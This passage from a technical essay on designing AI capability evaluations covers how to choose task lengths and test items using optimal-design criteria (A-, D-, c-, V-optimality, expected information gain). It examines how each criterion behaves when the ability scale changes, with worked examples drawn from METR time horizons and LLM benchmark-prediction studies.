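The slope of 1 was a round number and is probably too steep for recent models. METR's time-horizon estimates for Opus 4.6, about 12 hours at 50% success and a little over one hour at 80%, imply a slope β of about 0.6. With that slope and a 10-hour horizon, the D-optimal lengths would be 46 minutes and 131 hours. The success rates at those lengths would still be 82% and 18%, but a 131-hour task is more than three weeks of full-time work.

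Lacking extremely long tasks reduces efficiency only modestly. If 30 hours is the longest length available, the best second length is 1.7 hours when β = 1, and the design is 98% as efficient as the unrestricted optimum. When β = 0.6, the best second length is 22 minutes and the efficiency is 91%, so the evaluator needs about 10% more tasks for the same precision. Having too few long tasks is a more serious problem. The example requires 50 tasks at the upper length, while Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, spread over many lengths.

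Repeated runs of the same tasks can't replace additional tasks. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, a range that contains GPT-5's horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks and always failed on another third. More runs on those tasks would add almost no information, but the formulas above assume that every observation is independent.

Long tasks also take more human time. A comment on the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that timing people on two of METR's task collections, which was never completed, is several researcher-years of work. One person would take 49 hours to complete one task of each D-optimal length, compared with 22 hours for the lengths that are A-optimal in hours. If the total hours of human work are fixed instead of the number of tasks, the best symmetric pair by D-optimality shortens to 4.1 and 24.3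 hours, again whatever the parameters.

The task lengths are uncertain. METR calculates that 80% of the lengths it estimates without timing anyone are within a factor of four of the true value. A task with an estimated length of 46.8 hours could easily take anywhere from 12 to 187 hours, with a success rate from 46% to 5%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Given errors of this size, the difference between 44 and 46.8 hours is too small to matter, but the difference between 10.6 and 46.8 hours, which a change of criterion or unit can produce, still matters.

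The best lengths depend on the horizon and the slope, which are what the evaluator wants to find out. A moderate error in the horizon reduces the D-optimal design's efficiency only slightly. If the true horizon is 20 hours instead of the assumed 10, the tasks of 2.1 and 46.8 hours are still 93% efficient. Errors in the slope matter more. Atkinson and Woods calculate an efficiency of 75% when the true slope is half the assumed one and 58% when it is double. When it is four times the assumed slope, the efficiency is only 6%, because the tasks are so far apart that the model passes nearly all the short ones and fails nearly all the long ones. If the slope is uncertain, it is safer to overestimate it, because this keeps the lengths closer together.

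Atkinson and Woods explain that the usual remedy is to choose the tasks adaptively, a few at a time. An evaluator who does this with A-optimality has to keep the same units throughout, or the later tasks will be chosen for a different goal from the earlier ones.

Even then, using only two lengths would be unwise. As Atkinson and Woods point out, a design with as many distinct settings as parameters leaves no way to check the model, since a logistic curve can pass exactly through any two success rates between 0 and 1. The shape of the curve has a large effect on real estimates. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its results had improved, because the fitted curve became steeper. An evaluator who had tested only at 2.1 and 46.8 hours would have had no data to show that the logistic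 shape was wrong.

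## Stating what is to be estimated

Changing the scale changes the weights that A-optimality gives to different errors. For example, recording the time horizon in minutes gave errors in the slope almost no weight. An evaluator who states the weights to use, or the quantity the suite should estimate, will choose the same items on every scale.

### A scale is a set of weights

Let e be the error in a system's estimated abilities θ, a list with one entry for each ability. Let φ = h(θ) be another labelling, and let H be the matrix of derivatives ∂φ/∂θ, which is the inverse of the matrix J used earlier. A small error e on the first scale becomes He on the second. The sum of the squared entries of He is

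(He)ᵀ(He) = eᵀHᵀHe = tr(HᵀH·eeᵀ).

The average of eeᵀ is the covariance matrix of the estimates, which is approximately M⁻¹. Averaging both sides gives the formula used earlier to compare scales, now written with H instead of J:

sum of variances on φ = tr(W·M⁻¹), with W = HᵀH.

With two abilities, the right-hand side is W₁₁ times the first variance, plus W₂₂ times the second, plus 2W₁₂ times the covariance. Doubling the reading numbers, as before, gives the variances weights of 1 and 4. Reporting θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₂ instead of θ₁ and θ₂ gives W the rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), so the covariance also has a nonzero weight.

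Conversely, any positive definite weight matrix W can be factored as HᵀH, so every such set of weights corresponds to ordinary A-optimality on some scale. Two evaluators who disagree about which scale to use for A-optimality are disagreeing, perhaps without knowing it, about which errors matter more.

Imberg, Axelson-Fisk and Jonasson (2023), in *Optimal subsampling designs*, explain this geometrically. A-optimality minimises the expected squared straight-line distance between the estimate and the true value, and stretching an axis changes that distance. They show that D-optimality also has implicit weights. In their setting, where the sampling rate of each observation can vary continuously, the D-optimal design also minimises tr(W·M⁻¹) when W is that design's own information matrix. D-optimality is invariant because these weights change automatically with the scale, but the evaluator does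 not choose them.

### Stating the weights

Minimising tr(W·M⁻¹) for a stated W is the weighted-variance criterion, which *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review of the field, lists as L-optimality. Imberg and colleagues point out that it can be invariant, provided that the evaluator adapts the weights to the parameterisation. The conversion is

W_φ = JᵀWJ.

Since M_φ⁻¹ = J⁻¹M⁻¹(Jᵀ)⁻¹, the factors of J cancel inside the trace, and tr(W_φ·M_φ⁻¹) = tr(W·M⁻¹) for every suite. If an evaluator gives equal weight to coding and reading and someone then doubles the reading numbers, the converted weight on reading is 1/4 of the weight on coding, and the chosen suite stays the same. An evaluator who writes "equal weights" in the code and runs it on whatever scale the fitting software produces has not stated any weights in this sense.

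Weights are easier to state by reference to known systems. Suppose the evaluator judges that the difference in coding between two named models matters as much as the difference in reading between two others. If the first pair are 1.5 units apart and the second pair 0.5 units apart, an error of 1.5 in coding should count as much as an error of 0.5 in reading. The weights on squared error are therefore 1/1.5² for coding and 1/0.5² for reading, a ratio of 1 to 9. If the reading scale is doubled, the second gap becomes 1 and the reading weight falls to 1/1², which leaves the weighted squared error unchanged.

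An evaluator with no such judgement to make could divide each variance by the smallest variance that any suite within the budget could achieve for that ability. Dette proposed "standardized" criteria of this kind in 1997, and *Saturated locally optimal designs under differentiable optimality criteria* (2014) treats them as a special case of rescaling each parameter separately. The ratios have no units, so the choice of suite does not depend on the units used for each ability, though it can still depend on the choice of axes, which determines which abilities' variances are summed.

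Weights can fix E-optimality too. *On weighted optimality of experimental designs* (2016) interprets weighted E-optimality as minimising the largest weighted variance among the quantities of interest, and weighted A-optimality as minimising the average. Weights would not fix E-optimality's poor performance when items are chosen one at a time.

### Abilities that do not matter in themselves

An evaluator may want to measure coding using tasks that also require careful reading. Reading is then a nuisance ability, meaning that it affects the answers but nobody needs an estimate of it. The natural criterion is the variance of the coding estimate alone, which is the first diagonal entry of M⁻¹. This gives reading a weight of zero but still accounts for uncertainty about reading ability. If M has rows (3, 2) and (2, 3), the variance of the coding estimate is 0.6, whereas it would be 1/3 if reading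 ability were known exactly.

Changing the unit for reading does not affect this criterion, and changing the unit for coding multiplies every suite's result by the same factor. But the evaluator needs to identify coding ability by something other than its position in the list. If the axes are θ₁ + θ₂ and θ₂, the first coordinate is the sum of the two abilities, and coding ability is the first coordinate minus the second.

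If several abilities matter and the rest are nuisances, the evaluator must again choose how to combine the errors. Mulder and van der Linden discuss Dₛ-optimality, which minimises the determinant of the covariance matrix for the abilities of interest, and Aₛ-optimality, which minimises the sum of their variances. Only under Dₛ-optimality is the choice of items unaffected by changing the units of those abilities. The two criteria are the same when there is only one ability of interest.

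The best item for measuring coding can be one that requires no coding. Suppose a system has taken four tasks with discriminations (2, 1) for coding and reading, and two with discriminations (0, 1), with an even chance of passing each. The information matrix has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1.5), and the variance of the coding estimate is 0.75. A new task with discriminations (1, 0) would reduce it to 0.63, but one with discriminations (0, 1) would reduce it to 0.58. The first four tasks measure a mixture of the two abilities quite well, but when the system fails one of them, the evaluator can't tell whether the cause was weak coding or weak reading. A better estimate of reading helps to distinguish the two.

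Mulder and van der Linden derive the conditions for this result with three abilities. It occurs when the earlier items have measured the nuisance abilities poorly and the candidate items' discrimination is below a limit, which is about 2.16 in the example. Above that limit, a pure coding task is better than a pure reading task of the same discrimination. An evaluator who removes every reading task from the pool because only coding is of interest may therefore measure coding less well.

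In their simulated tests of two abilities, treating the second as a nuisance lowered the mean squared error for the first to 0.383, compared with 0.432 under D-optimality and 0.439 under A-optimality. The error for the second ability rose to 0.525, compared with 0.454 and 0.429 respectively. The improvement for the first ability is only about twice its standard error, but the variances calculated at the end of the tests were also lower (0.439, against 0.499 and 0.469). Most of the chosen items mainly tested the first ability, and a few mainly tested the second.

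### One weighted combination

An evaluator may need only one number, such as an average of coding and reading. The criterion is then the variance of λ·θ = λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂ + …, where λ is the list of weights. This variance is λᵀM⁻¹λ, and minimising it is called c-optimality. Van der Linden (1999), in *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing with a Minimum Error-Variance Criterion*, proposed an adaptive test that chooses each item this way.

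In a 1997 report with the same title, van der Linden gives three uses for the weights. They can reflect how much each ability contributes to a later outcome the test should predict, be zero for nuisance abilities, or change during the test so that different sections measure different abilities. In simulations with a pool of 500 items and two abilities, the weights hardly affected the accuracy of the combined estimate, but test length mattered a great deal. Ten items were too few, 30 worked reasonably well, and with 50 the errors were negligible. However, the weights on the first ability ranged only from 0.25 to 0.5, and the pool contained items with many different balances of discrimination between the two abilities. A pool whose items mostly favour one ability could give different results.

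The variance of a weighted combination includes the covariance, which a weighted sum of variances leaves out. The two are easy to confuse, and Mulder and van der Linden themselves describe the 1999 method as one that weights the individual variances. The following table returns to the earlier choice between a mixed item, with discriminations (0.5, 1), and a coding item, with discriminations (0.8, 0), and shows how much each reduces the variance in question. The information so far has rows (3, 2) and (2, 3). Here φ₁ = θ₁ is coding and φ₂ = 2θ₂ is reading with its numbers doubled.

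| Target | On the original scale | With reading doubled | Mixed item | Coding item | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of both variances | Var θ₁ + Var θ₂ | Var φ₁ + ¼Var φ₂ | 0.039 | 0.076 | Coding |
| Coding alone | θ₁ | φ₁ | 0.002 | 0.053 | Coding |
| Reading alone | θ₂ | ½φ₂ | 0.037 | 0.023 | Mixed |
| Average | ½θ₁ + ½θ₂ | ½φ₁ + ¼φ₂ | 0.0052 | 0.0015 | Mixed |
| Three quarters coding | ¾θ₁ + ¼θ₂ | ¾φ₁ + ⅛φ₂ | 0.0001 | 0.0179 | Coding |

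Every figure is the same on both scales, because each target is the same quantity written differently. The chosen item depends on the target. With equal weights on the two abilities, minimising the sum of their variances selects the coding item, but minimising the variance of their average selects the mixed item. The errors in the two abilities are negatively correlated, so they partly cancel in the average. Its variance is 0.1, compared with 2.0 for the difference between the abilities. The coding item is good at reducing the variance of the difference, but this doesn't help someone who reports only the average.

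Mulder and van der Linden's simulations show how much this can matter. For the plain average of two abilities, c-optimality had a mean squared error of 0.033, compared with 0.036 for D-optimality and 0.048 for A-optimality. Its advantage over D-optimality could be due to chance, but its advantage over A-optimality is too large for that. In exchange, c-optimality had much larger errors in the separate abilities, 0.649 and 0.616. These figures imply a typical error of about 0.18 in the average and about 1.5 in the difference between the abilities, so a suite like this is unsuitable for judging whether a system is better at one ability than the other.

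They also tried a combination with three quarters of the weight on the first ability. Tests designed for that combination estimated it with an error of 0.117. Tests designed for the plain average had an error of 0.191, which is 63% higher, while tests designed for the first ability alone did nearly as well (0.118). The weights may therefore not need to be stated exactly, but they do have to be roughly right.

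When one system takes the test, having a single target also means that nonlinear changes of scale don't affect the choice of suite. If the target is a smooth function of the abilities, the evaluator replaces λ with the target's slopes with respect to θ, which convert along with the other quantities when the abilities are reparameterised. Changing the scale of the target multiplies its variance by the same number for every suite, as with the 50% time horizon. With two or more targets, the evaluator has to add up their errors, so their units matter again.

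### Predictions on target tasks

For many evaluators, abilities are only a means of predicting how a system will perform on tasks that it has not taken. They can make those predictions the target directly. Suppose target item t has discriminations a_t. The log-odds that the system passes it are a_t·θ − b_t, and the variance of the predicted log-odds is a_tᵀM⁻¹a_t. Adding this up over the target items gives

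tr(W·M⁻¹), with W = Σ a_t·a_tᵀ.

This is V-optimality, in the form that minimises errors in log-odds. The weights convert automatically, because a change of units or axes changes the target items' discriminations in just the way that W requires. If the targets are one item with discriminations (1, 0) and four with (0, 1), the weights on coding and reading are 1 and 4. Doubling the reading numbers produced the same weights, but here they arise because there are four times as many reading items as coding items to predict.

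Write C for the current covariance matrix M⁻¹. Adding an item with discriminations a reduces the summed variance by

g·aᵀCWCa / (1 + g·aᵀCa).

An adaptive test can calculate the Fisher information of every unused item and choose the item with the most. Krumdick and colleagues used this rule in the largest study so far of such methods on language models.

Krumdick and colleagues collected answers from 65 language models to 109,564 items, covering 163 tasks from 27 benchmarks. Their response model has three factors, including a general factor that affects every item. In a preliminary analysis, a single factor had explained almost 70% of the variance in the answers. In each of 20 random splits, they fitted the response model to the answers of 55 language models and tested it on the other ten. They used each test model's answers to selected items from some tasks to predict its accuracy on other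 tasks.

With 16 adaptively chosen items, the predictions for 112 such tasks were off by less than 7 percentage points on average, and with 128 items, by less than 6. Some of this error would remain even if the abilities were known exactly, because accuracy on each target task was measured on 128 held-out items. If the true accuracy is 50%, chance alone moves a score on 128 items by about 3.5 points on average.

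Items also differ greatly in cost. For GPT-4o, an average question about faulty tables from one reasoning benchmark cost 60 times as much as a question about world religions from MMLU. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each item's score by its expected number of tokens. This reduced the tokens needed to reach an error of 7 points from 141,000 to 22,000, while random selection needed almost 400,000. Simply choosing the cheapest items worked much worse. Dividing by cost does not reintroduce the problem of scale, because token counts do not depend on how ability is parameterised.

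The three-factor method's advantage over a single-ability model depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. For fixed suites of up to 32 items, choosing items by Fisher information under a one-ability 2PL model did about as well. With adaptive selection, the three-factor method had a clearer lead, and at 128 items its error was lower on every task. When all the items came from one benchmark and the aim was to predict accuracy on its other items, the two methods hardly differed. The next table gives the average error in percentage points for that case.

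| Method | 2 items | 8 items | 16 items | 32 items | 128 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three factors, V-optimality | 8.53 | 6.42 | 5.46 | 4.58 | 3.38 |
| One ability, Fisher information | 8.93 | 6.48 | 5.39 | 4.67 | 3.41 |
| Linear regression | 10.20 | 7.90 | 6.33 | 5.29 | 3.74 |

An evaluator who is shortening a single benchmark can therefore use one ability and avoid the question of how to weight several.

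Regression did better across many tasks when there were plenty of items. In the comparison of fixed suites, it overtook the three-factor method at 1,024 items. Regression could fit a new formula for each target task and set of chosen items, whereas the response model makes all its predictions from three numbers. With that many answers, the response model's simplifications probably hurt its predictions more than they help.

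These results are good evidence for choosing items by what they predict, but weaker evidence that V-optimality is better than other criteria used with the same response model. Krumdick and colleagues adopted V-optimality because it did best in preliminary experiments, but their main comparisons are with random items, items spread evenly over tasks, and representatives of clusters. It is also uncertain how well the results apply to current systems, because the 65 models exclude those that reason at length before answering. A small additional test of one reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, used eight tasks to learn from and eight to predict, and found no significant loss of accuracy at several reasoning budgets. Nearly all the tasks were short questions with clear answers, so the three factors may leave out abilities that long agentic tasks require.

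Smola (2026), in *Submodular Benchmark Selection*, studied how to choose a few whole benchmarks to run on a new model so that its scores on the rest can be predicted from the correlations between benchmarks. The study used 11 tables of public results to compare rules that reward predictive accuracy with rules that reward information, measured by entropy or mutual information. A rule that credits each benchmark with its best single predictor among those chosen was never significantly worse than either information rule, and it was significantly better in roughly half to two thirds of the comparisons. The entropy rule tends to pick a benchmark that resembles no other, because its score is the hardest to predict, but that score is of little help in predicting the rest. Like D-optimality, both information measures count halving a tiny error as much as halving a large one.

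### Whether the problem has only moved

A sceptic could reply, with some justification, that the evaluator still has to choose a scale, only now for predictions instead of abilities. The target matrix in Krumdick and colleagues' method adds up squared errors in log-odds, but their reported results are errors in accuracy. A small error in the log-odds becomes an error P(1 − P) times as large in the pass probability. This factor is 0.25 for a target item with P = 0.5 and 0.0475 for one with P = 0.95. Because the errors are squared, an evaluator who cares about accuracy should give the first item about 28 times the weight of the second, whereas the log-odds version weights them equally.

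Fisher information provides a compromise, with weights proportional to P(1 − P), or about 5 to 1. Imberg and colleagues derive such weights by measuring error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the estimated model. For test items, W is then the information matrix of the target items. This criterion is invariant to any smooth relabelling of the abilities. In their experiments on choosing which traffic-safety observations to analyse, their invariant weighted criteria were 92 to 99% as efficient as D-optimality, measured by the D-optimality criterion, and required far less computation. A-optimality was only 46% and 60% efficient in two of the examples.

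The weights can change which item is chosen. Suppose the target consists of ten coding items with discriminations (1, 0), which the system has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and 100 reading items with discriminations (0, 1), which it has a 95% chance of answering correctly. The candidates are again the mixed item and the coding item. The table shows the reduction in total weighted error, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

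| Error that counts | Weight at P = 0.5 to weight at P = 0.95 | Mixed item | Coding item | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 1 to 1 | 3.70 | 2.86 | Mixed |
| Fisher-information weights | 5.3 to 1 | 0.18 | 0.24 | Coding |
| Accuracy | 27.7 to 1 | 0.010 | 0.038 | Coding |
| Failure rate, in proportion | 1 to 3.6 | 3.33 | 2.24 | Mixed |

The last row is for an evaluator who thinks in terms of failure rates. Going from 50% to 54% accuracy and going from 95% to 99% are both gains of four percentage points, but the second cuts failures to a fifth, so it may matter far more to someone deploying the system.

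A choice remains, but it is a better one because people who use the results can argue about whether 4 points of accuracy matter equally everywhere or whether halving the failure rate is what counts. They know what these quantities mean and can later compare the predictions with what the system does. Nobody outside the fitting process can say whether an error of 0.3 on the second latent factor is serious, and the answer would change if someone rotated the factors.

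One practical argument for log-odds is that the log-odds matrix is the same for every system, so the evaluator can calculate it once. Weights based on accuracy depend on the system's chance of passing each target item, which the evaluator is still trying to estimate. An adaptive test can update these weights as it goes, but a poor early estimate will give poor weights.

An evaluator who wants to minimise errors in accuracy by task, as Krumdick and colleagues report it, should also add up the variances of each task's predicted average, with equal weight for each task, rather than add up the target items separately. Otherwise a task with 1,000 items in the target set counts far more than one with 100. In the example above, counting coding and reading as one task each would strengthen the case for the coding item.

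The scale of the predictions may sometimes matter less than these examples suggest. Smola measures errors in units of each benchmark's standard deviation across earlier models, which gives a benchmark with little variation as much weight as one with a lot. Converting the scores to log-odds first did not improve the predictions.

The list of targets can matter at least as much as the scale. Of the 163 tasks that Krumdick and colleagues collected, 57 are MMLU subjects, so weighting all tasks equally gives MMLU about a third of the total weight. An evaluator who weighted all benchmarks equally would be looking for a different suite, whatever scale was used for capabilities.

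## Uncertain abilities: priors, point estimates and information gain

Even with an invariant criterion, the evaluator has to calculate information at a particular ability, which must be estimated from a few answers. Two evaluators with the same answers, item curves and beliefs about the system can still arrive at estimates that correspond to different abilities, and so choose different items.

### Estimates that move with the scale

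The maximum-likelihood estimate is the ability at which the observed answers are most probable. Relabelling does not change the probability of the answers at any ability, so the estimate on φ is the new label of the estimate on θ. Early in an adaptive test, a system has often passed or failed every item so far, which makes the maximum-likelihood estimate infinite. Evaluators therefore usually start from a prior for ability, update it with each answer, and summarise the posterior by its mode (the peak) or its mean.

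Neither the peak nor the mean of the ability distribution is preserved when θ is converted to φ by a nonlinear function. The density on φ is the density on θ multiplied by dθ/dφ. This factor is larger where φ changes slowly with θ, so the peak moves towards that region. The mean moves because averaging and nonlinear functions can't be swapped. For example, if φ = e^θ, the average of φ is not e raised to the average of θ.

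Suppose the posterior for θ is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.8. On the θ scale, the mode and the mean are both 1. On the e^θ scale, the mode of the same posterior is e^(1 − 0.64), which corresponds to θ = 0.36, and the mean is e^(1 + 0.32), which corresponds to θ = 1.32. If the pool contains three items with a = 2 and difficulties of 0.4, 1.0 and 1.4, an evaluator who works on the θ scale gives the item with difficulty 1.0 next. On the e^θ scale, an evaluator who uses the mode gives the item with difficulty 0.4, and one who uses the mean gives the item with difficulty 1.4. If the system's true ability is θ = 1, these two items provide 71% and 86%, respectively, as much information as the item with difficulty 1.0.

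The effect shrinks as answers accumulate. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the mode and mean on the e^θ scale correspond to θ = 0.99 and θ = 1.005, which would rarely change the choice of item. With one ability, an evaluator can avoid the problem by using the posterior median, because an increasing relabelling keeps half of the probability on each side of the median.

### Adding the prior to the information matrix

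With several abilities, a prior does a second job. It makes the information matrix invertible before the system has answered enough items, and it lets an answer about one ability count as evidence about another. Segall (1996), in *Multidimensional Adaptive Testing*, built both uses into D-optimality. If S is the prior covariance matrix of the abilities and M is the information from the answers so far, the next item is the one that maximises

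det(M + g·aaᵀ + S⁻¹),

calculated at the posterior mode. The matrix S⁻¹ is the prior's precision. The rule treats the posterior as approximately normal and shrinks the volume of its ellipsoid as much as possible.

Segall tested the method in simulations of a US military aptitude battery with nine subtests and 1,145 items, where the true abilities had correlations between 0.15 and 0.91. Tests of 80 items chosen and scored this way were about as reliable as, or more reliable than, nine separate adaptive tests with 120 items in total. Much of the gain came from the scoring, since rescoring the items from the separate tests with the correlated prior produced most of the increase in reliability on many subtests.

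A linear change of scale doesn't affect the choice of items if the evaluator transforms the prior to the new scale as well. The prior precision becomes JᵀS⁻¹J, so the whole sum inside the determinant transforms in the same way as M, and the earlier proof for D-optimality applies. The posterior mode on the new scale is also the old mode transformed by the same linear change.

The invariance fails if each evaluator imposes a standard normal prior (independent abilities, each with variance 1) on whatever scale they use. Suppose one evaluator describes systems by coding and reading, and the other by coding and the total of the two. Before the test starts, the candidates are a mixed item with discriminations (1, 1) for coding and reading and a reading item with (0, 1), each with an even chance of a pass. The rule selects the item whose log-odds are most uncertain. For the first evaluator, the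 total has variance 2 and reading has variance 1, so the mixed item comes first. For the second, the total has variance 1 and reading, which is the total minus coding, has variance 2, so the reading item comes first. The second evaluator has also assumed, probably unintentionally, that coding and reading have a correlation of −0.71.

Curved changes of scale cause problems even when both evaluators start from the same prior, because a distribution that is normal on one scale is not normal on the other. In the earlier example, the usual normal approximation on e^θ is centred at the mode, 1.43, with a standard deviation of 1.15. It puts about 11% of the probability below zero, although e^θ is always positive.

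### Expected information gain

An evaluator can avoid both the point estimate and the normal approximation by asking how much the next answer is likely to change the beliefs about ability. Lindley proposed a measure of this in 1956, taking it from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Let p(θ) be the current distribution of ability, P(u | θ) the probability of answer u from a system of ability θ, and P(u) its average over p(θ). The expected information gain is

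EIG = Σᵤ ∫ p(θ)·P(u | θ)·log[P(u | θ)/P(u)] dθ.

This quantity, also called the mutual information between the answer and the ability, equals the current uncertainty about the answer minus the average uncertainty that would remain if the ability were known. It also equals the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence of the updated distribution of ability from the current one.

Invariance holds because a relabelling changes neither the probability of an answer from a given system nor p(θ)dθ, the probability that the ability lies in a given small range. Every term is therefore the same on φ. This is true for any one-to-one relabelling, even one that is not linear or increasing, provided the evaluators convert the distribution of ability to φ.

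Lindley originally defined information gain using entropies. Gopalan (2015) points out in *Quantifying the information of the prior and likelihood in parametric Bayesian modeling* that this version is invariant to reparameterisation only on average over the possible answers. The entropy of a density depends on the scale. If a pass would raise the mean of θ by 0.3, the fall in entropy after a pass is 0.3 smaller on e^θ than on θ (in natural-log units). A fail would lower the mean, so the fall in entropy after a fail is larger on e^θ. The two differences cancel when each is weighted by the probability of that answer. The Kullback–Leibler version is invariant even for a single answer.

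Suppose a system is equally likely to be at θ = 0 or θ = 2, and consider a medium item with a = 2 and b = 1. The system has a 12% chance of passing in the first case and 88% in the second, or 50% overall, so the uncertainty about its answer is one bit. Knowing the ability would leave 0.53 bits in either case, so the expected information gain is 0.47 bits. If ability is expressed as e^θ instead, the two possible values are 1 and 7.39, but the pass probabilities and the expected gain are the same.

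The next table compares this item with a hard one (a = 3, b = 2). The middle row averages Fisher information over the two possible abilities.

| Rule | On θ: medium item | On θ: hard item | On e^θ: medium item | On e^θ: hard item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information at the posterior mean | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.047 | 0.067 |
| Average information | 0.42 | 1.14 | 0.21 | 0.032 |
| Expected information gain, in bits | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

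Under each of the first two rules, changing the scale changes which item is chosen, but the changes go in opposite directions. The mean of e^θ corresponds to θ = 1.43, which is closer to the hard item's difficulty. Averaging has the same weakness as adding up information over a cohort.

When the posterior is narrow, the expected information gain from one item is about v·I/2 in natural-log units, where v is the posterior variance and I is the item's Fisher information. Relabelling the ability scale multiplies v and divides I by the same factor, so the product stays the same, and the best item is the one with the most Fisher information. With several abilities, *Optimal experimental design* shows that maximising the gain is the same as Bayesian D-optimality when the observations are linear in the parameters and all distributions are normal. Pass/fail answers do not meet those conditions, so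 Segall's rule only approximates the gain, though the approximation improves as the test gets longer. *Adjoint-Compatible Surrogates of the Expected Information Gain for Optimal Experimental Design* (2026) notes more generally that Fisher-based designs may not maximise information gain when the model is nonlinear.

### Divergence over a range of abilities

Psychometricians had a more practical worry about point estimates. An item can be excellent at the estimated ability and useless at the true one. In 1996, Chang and Ying, in *A Global Information Approach to Computerized Adaptive Testing*, suggested judging each item by how well it separates the estimate from a whole range of other abilities. If P̂ is the pass probability at the estimate and P the pass probability at some other ability θ, the item's Kullback–Leibler information about the pair is

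K(θ) = P̂·log(P̂/P) + (1 − P̂)·log((1 − P̂)/(1 − P)).

This is the average evidence, on a log scale, that an answer would provide for the estimate over θ if the estimate were right. It depends only on pass probabilities, so for any given pair of systems it does not change with the parameterisation.

Chang and Ying compare items by integrating K(θ) over an interval that is centred on the estimate and narrows as the test proceeds. This makes the comparison depend on the scale of θ again, because the integral gives equal weight to equal lengths of θ, which are not equal lengths of e^θ. They write that they chose this uniform weighting "for convenience".

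Suppose an evaluator estimates ability at θ = 0 and is choosing between an easy item (a = 2.2, b = −1) and a hard item (a = 2, b = 1). Over the range from θ = −2 to θ = 2, the easy item scores 1.38 and the hard item 1.25. If a second evaluator covers the same range of abilities but gives equal weight to equal lengths of e^θ, the easy item scores 1.5 and the hard item 4.8, because most of the range on that scale lies above the estimate, where the hard item separates systems better. Fisher information at θ = 0 favours the easy item on both scales, so in this case scoring items over a range to allow for a poor estimate makes the choice depend on the scale.

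Chang and Ying also describe a version that weights each ability by its posterior probability. If the posterior is proper (its total probability is 1) and the evaluators convert it when they change scales, those weights are the same on every scale. The scale can still affect which items are chosen, because K(θ) compares each ability with a point estimate. Veldkamp (2010), in *Bayesian Item Selection in Constrained Adaptive Testing Using Shadow Tests*, uses the posterior mean as that estimate, and the posterior mean can represent a different ability on a different scale. The median, or the maximum-likelihood estimate where it exists, would represent the same ability on every scale. Expected information gain avoids this problem because it compares the answer expected from each ability with the answer expected overall, not with the answer expected at a point estimate.

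In Chang and Ying's simulations, their index clearly reduced bias at three of the eight true abilities, all three low. At the other five, it did about as well as Fisher information or slightly better. In a second study, with 254 items from a national reading assessment, the two methods had essentially the same errors after 30 items. Xu and Douglas, in *Computerized Adaptive Testing under Nonparametric IRT Models*, likewise found that rules based on Shannon entropy and Kullback–Leibler information become equivalent to maximum Fisher information in long tests.

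### Posterior-weighted criteria

Before computers were fast enough to do otherwise, adaptive tests that used a prior replaced the posterior by a normal curve after every answer. van der Linden (1998), in *Bayesian item-selection criteria for adaptive testing*, proposed several criteria that use the true posterior instead. This removes the error from the normal approximation, but it does not make the criteria invariant. Veldkamp sets out the main ones:

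- Posterior-weighted information averages an item's Fisher information over the posterior. This is the middle row of the table above.
- Minimum posterior variance selects the item expected to leave the smallest variance in ability.
- Maximum expected information considers both possible answers to the next item, works out the new estimate and the test's information there in each case, and weights the two by their probabilities.

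The variance criterion depends on the scale for the same reason as A-optimality. Suppose abilities of 0, 1 and 2 are equally likely, and two very sharp items are available. The first separates 0 from 1 and 2, and the second separates 2 from 0 and 1. Each would leave an expected variance of 0.17 on θ, but on e^θ the first would leave 3.64 and the second only 0.49. Maximum expected information depends on the scale for two reasons. Changing the scale moves the posterior means to different abilities, and the information after a pass and after a fail is calculated at different abilities, which have different conversion factors.

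These criteria are used to improve accuracy in short tests. The report version, *Bayesian item selection criteria for adaptive testing* (1996), recommends a criterion of the third kind for short adaptive tests, after a study with 300 items in which it had excellent mean squared error for extreme abilities. Veldkamp adds that an informative prior pulls estimates inward in short tests, though it usually lowers the mean squared error, and that all the Bayesian criteria come to agree with maximum Fisher information as the test gets longer. These comparisons measure error as squared distance on θ, so the ranking of the criteria could change on another scale.

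### What information gain costs

With one ability, a computer can easily calculate the expected information gain of each item in the pool by summing the formula over a few dozen values of θ. But with 20 values for each ability, three abilities require 8,000 combinations and Segall's nine would require about 512 billion, which helps to explain why he used the posterior mode. Choosing a whole suite at once also takes a lot of computation, because the gains from separate items do not simply add up. The exact gain depends on every possible pattern of answers, and 20 pass/fail items have more than a million patterns.

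The result also depends on the prior. In the two-value example, the medium item is better if the system has an even chance of being at θ = 2. If the evaluator believes that chance is only 1%, the hard item is better, with a gain of 0.029 bits compared with 0.022 for the medium one. Weak systems pass the medium item by luck too often for a pass to be good evidence of something so unlikely. Invariance therefore guarantees agreement only between evaluators who have the same prior.

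A more basic limit is that the gain does not depend on which errors matter. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives it from the logarithmic scoring rule, which scores a forecast only by the probability it gave to the true value, so probability placed close to the truth counts no more than probability placed far away. Suppose a system is equally likely to have an ability of 0, 0.2, 0.4 or 3, and each of two items shows with certainty whether that ability is above or below the item's difficulty. An item with difficulty 0.3 splits the possibilities in half and gains 1 bit. An item with difficulty 1.7 separates only 3 from the rest and gains 0.81 bits. An evaluator maximising the gain therefore picks the first item, and may still be unable to tell 0.4 from 3 afterwards. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge, not to reach decisions.

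The remedy is again to name a target. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (2023) notes that an evaluator can define the gain for almost any quantity of interest. If the question is whether the system is more capable than a named system at θ = 2, the second item provides 0.81 bits about the answer and the first provides 0.31. The choice remains invariant because both evaluators can locate the named system on their own scales. In a physical example from *Optimal experimental design*, the best place for a sensor depends strongly on whether the aim is to locate a pollution source or to predict the concentration elsewhere.

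### Uncertain item parameters

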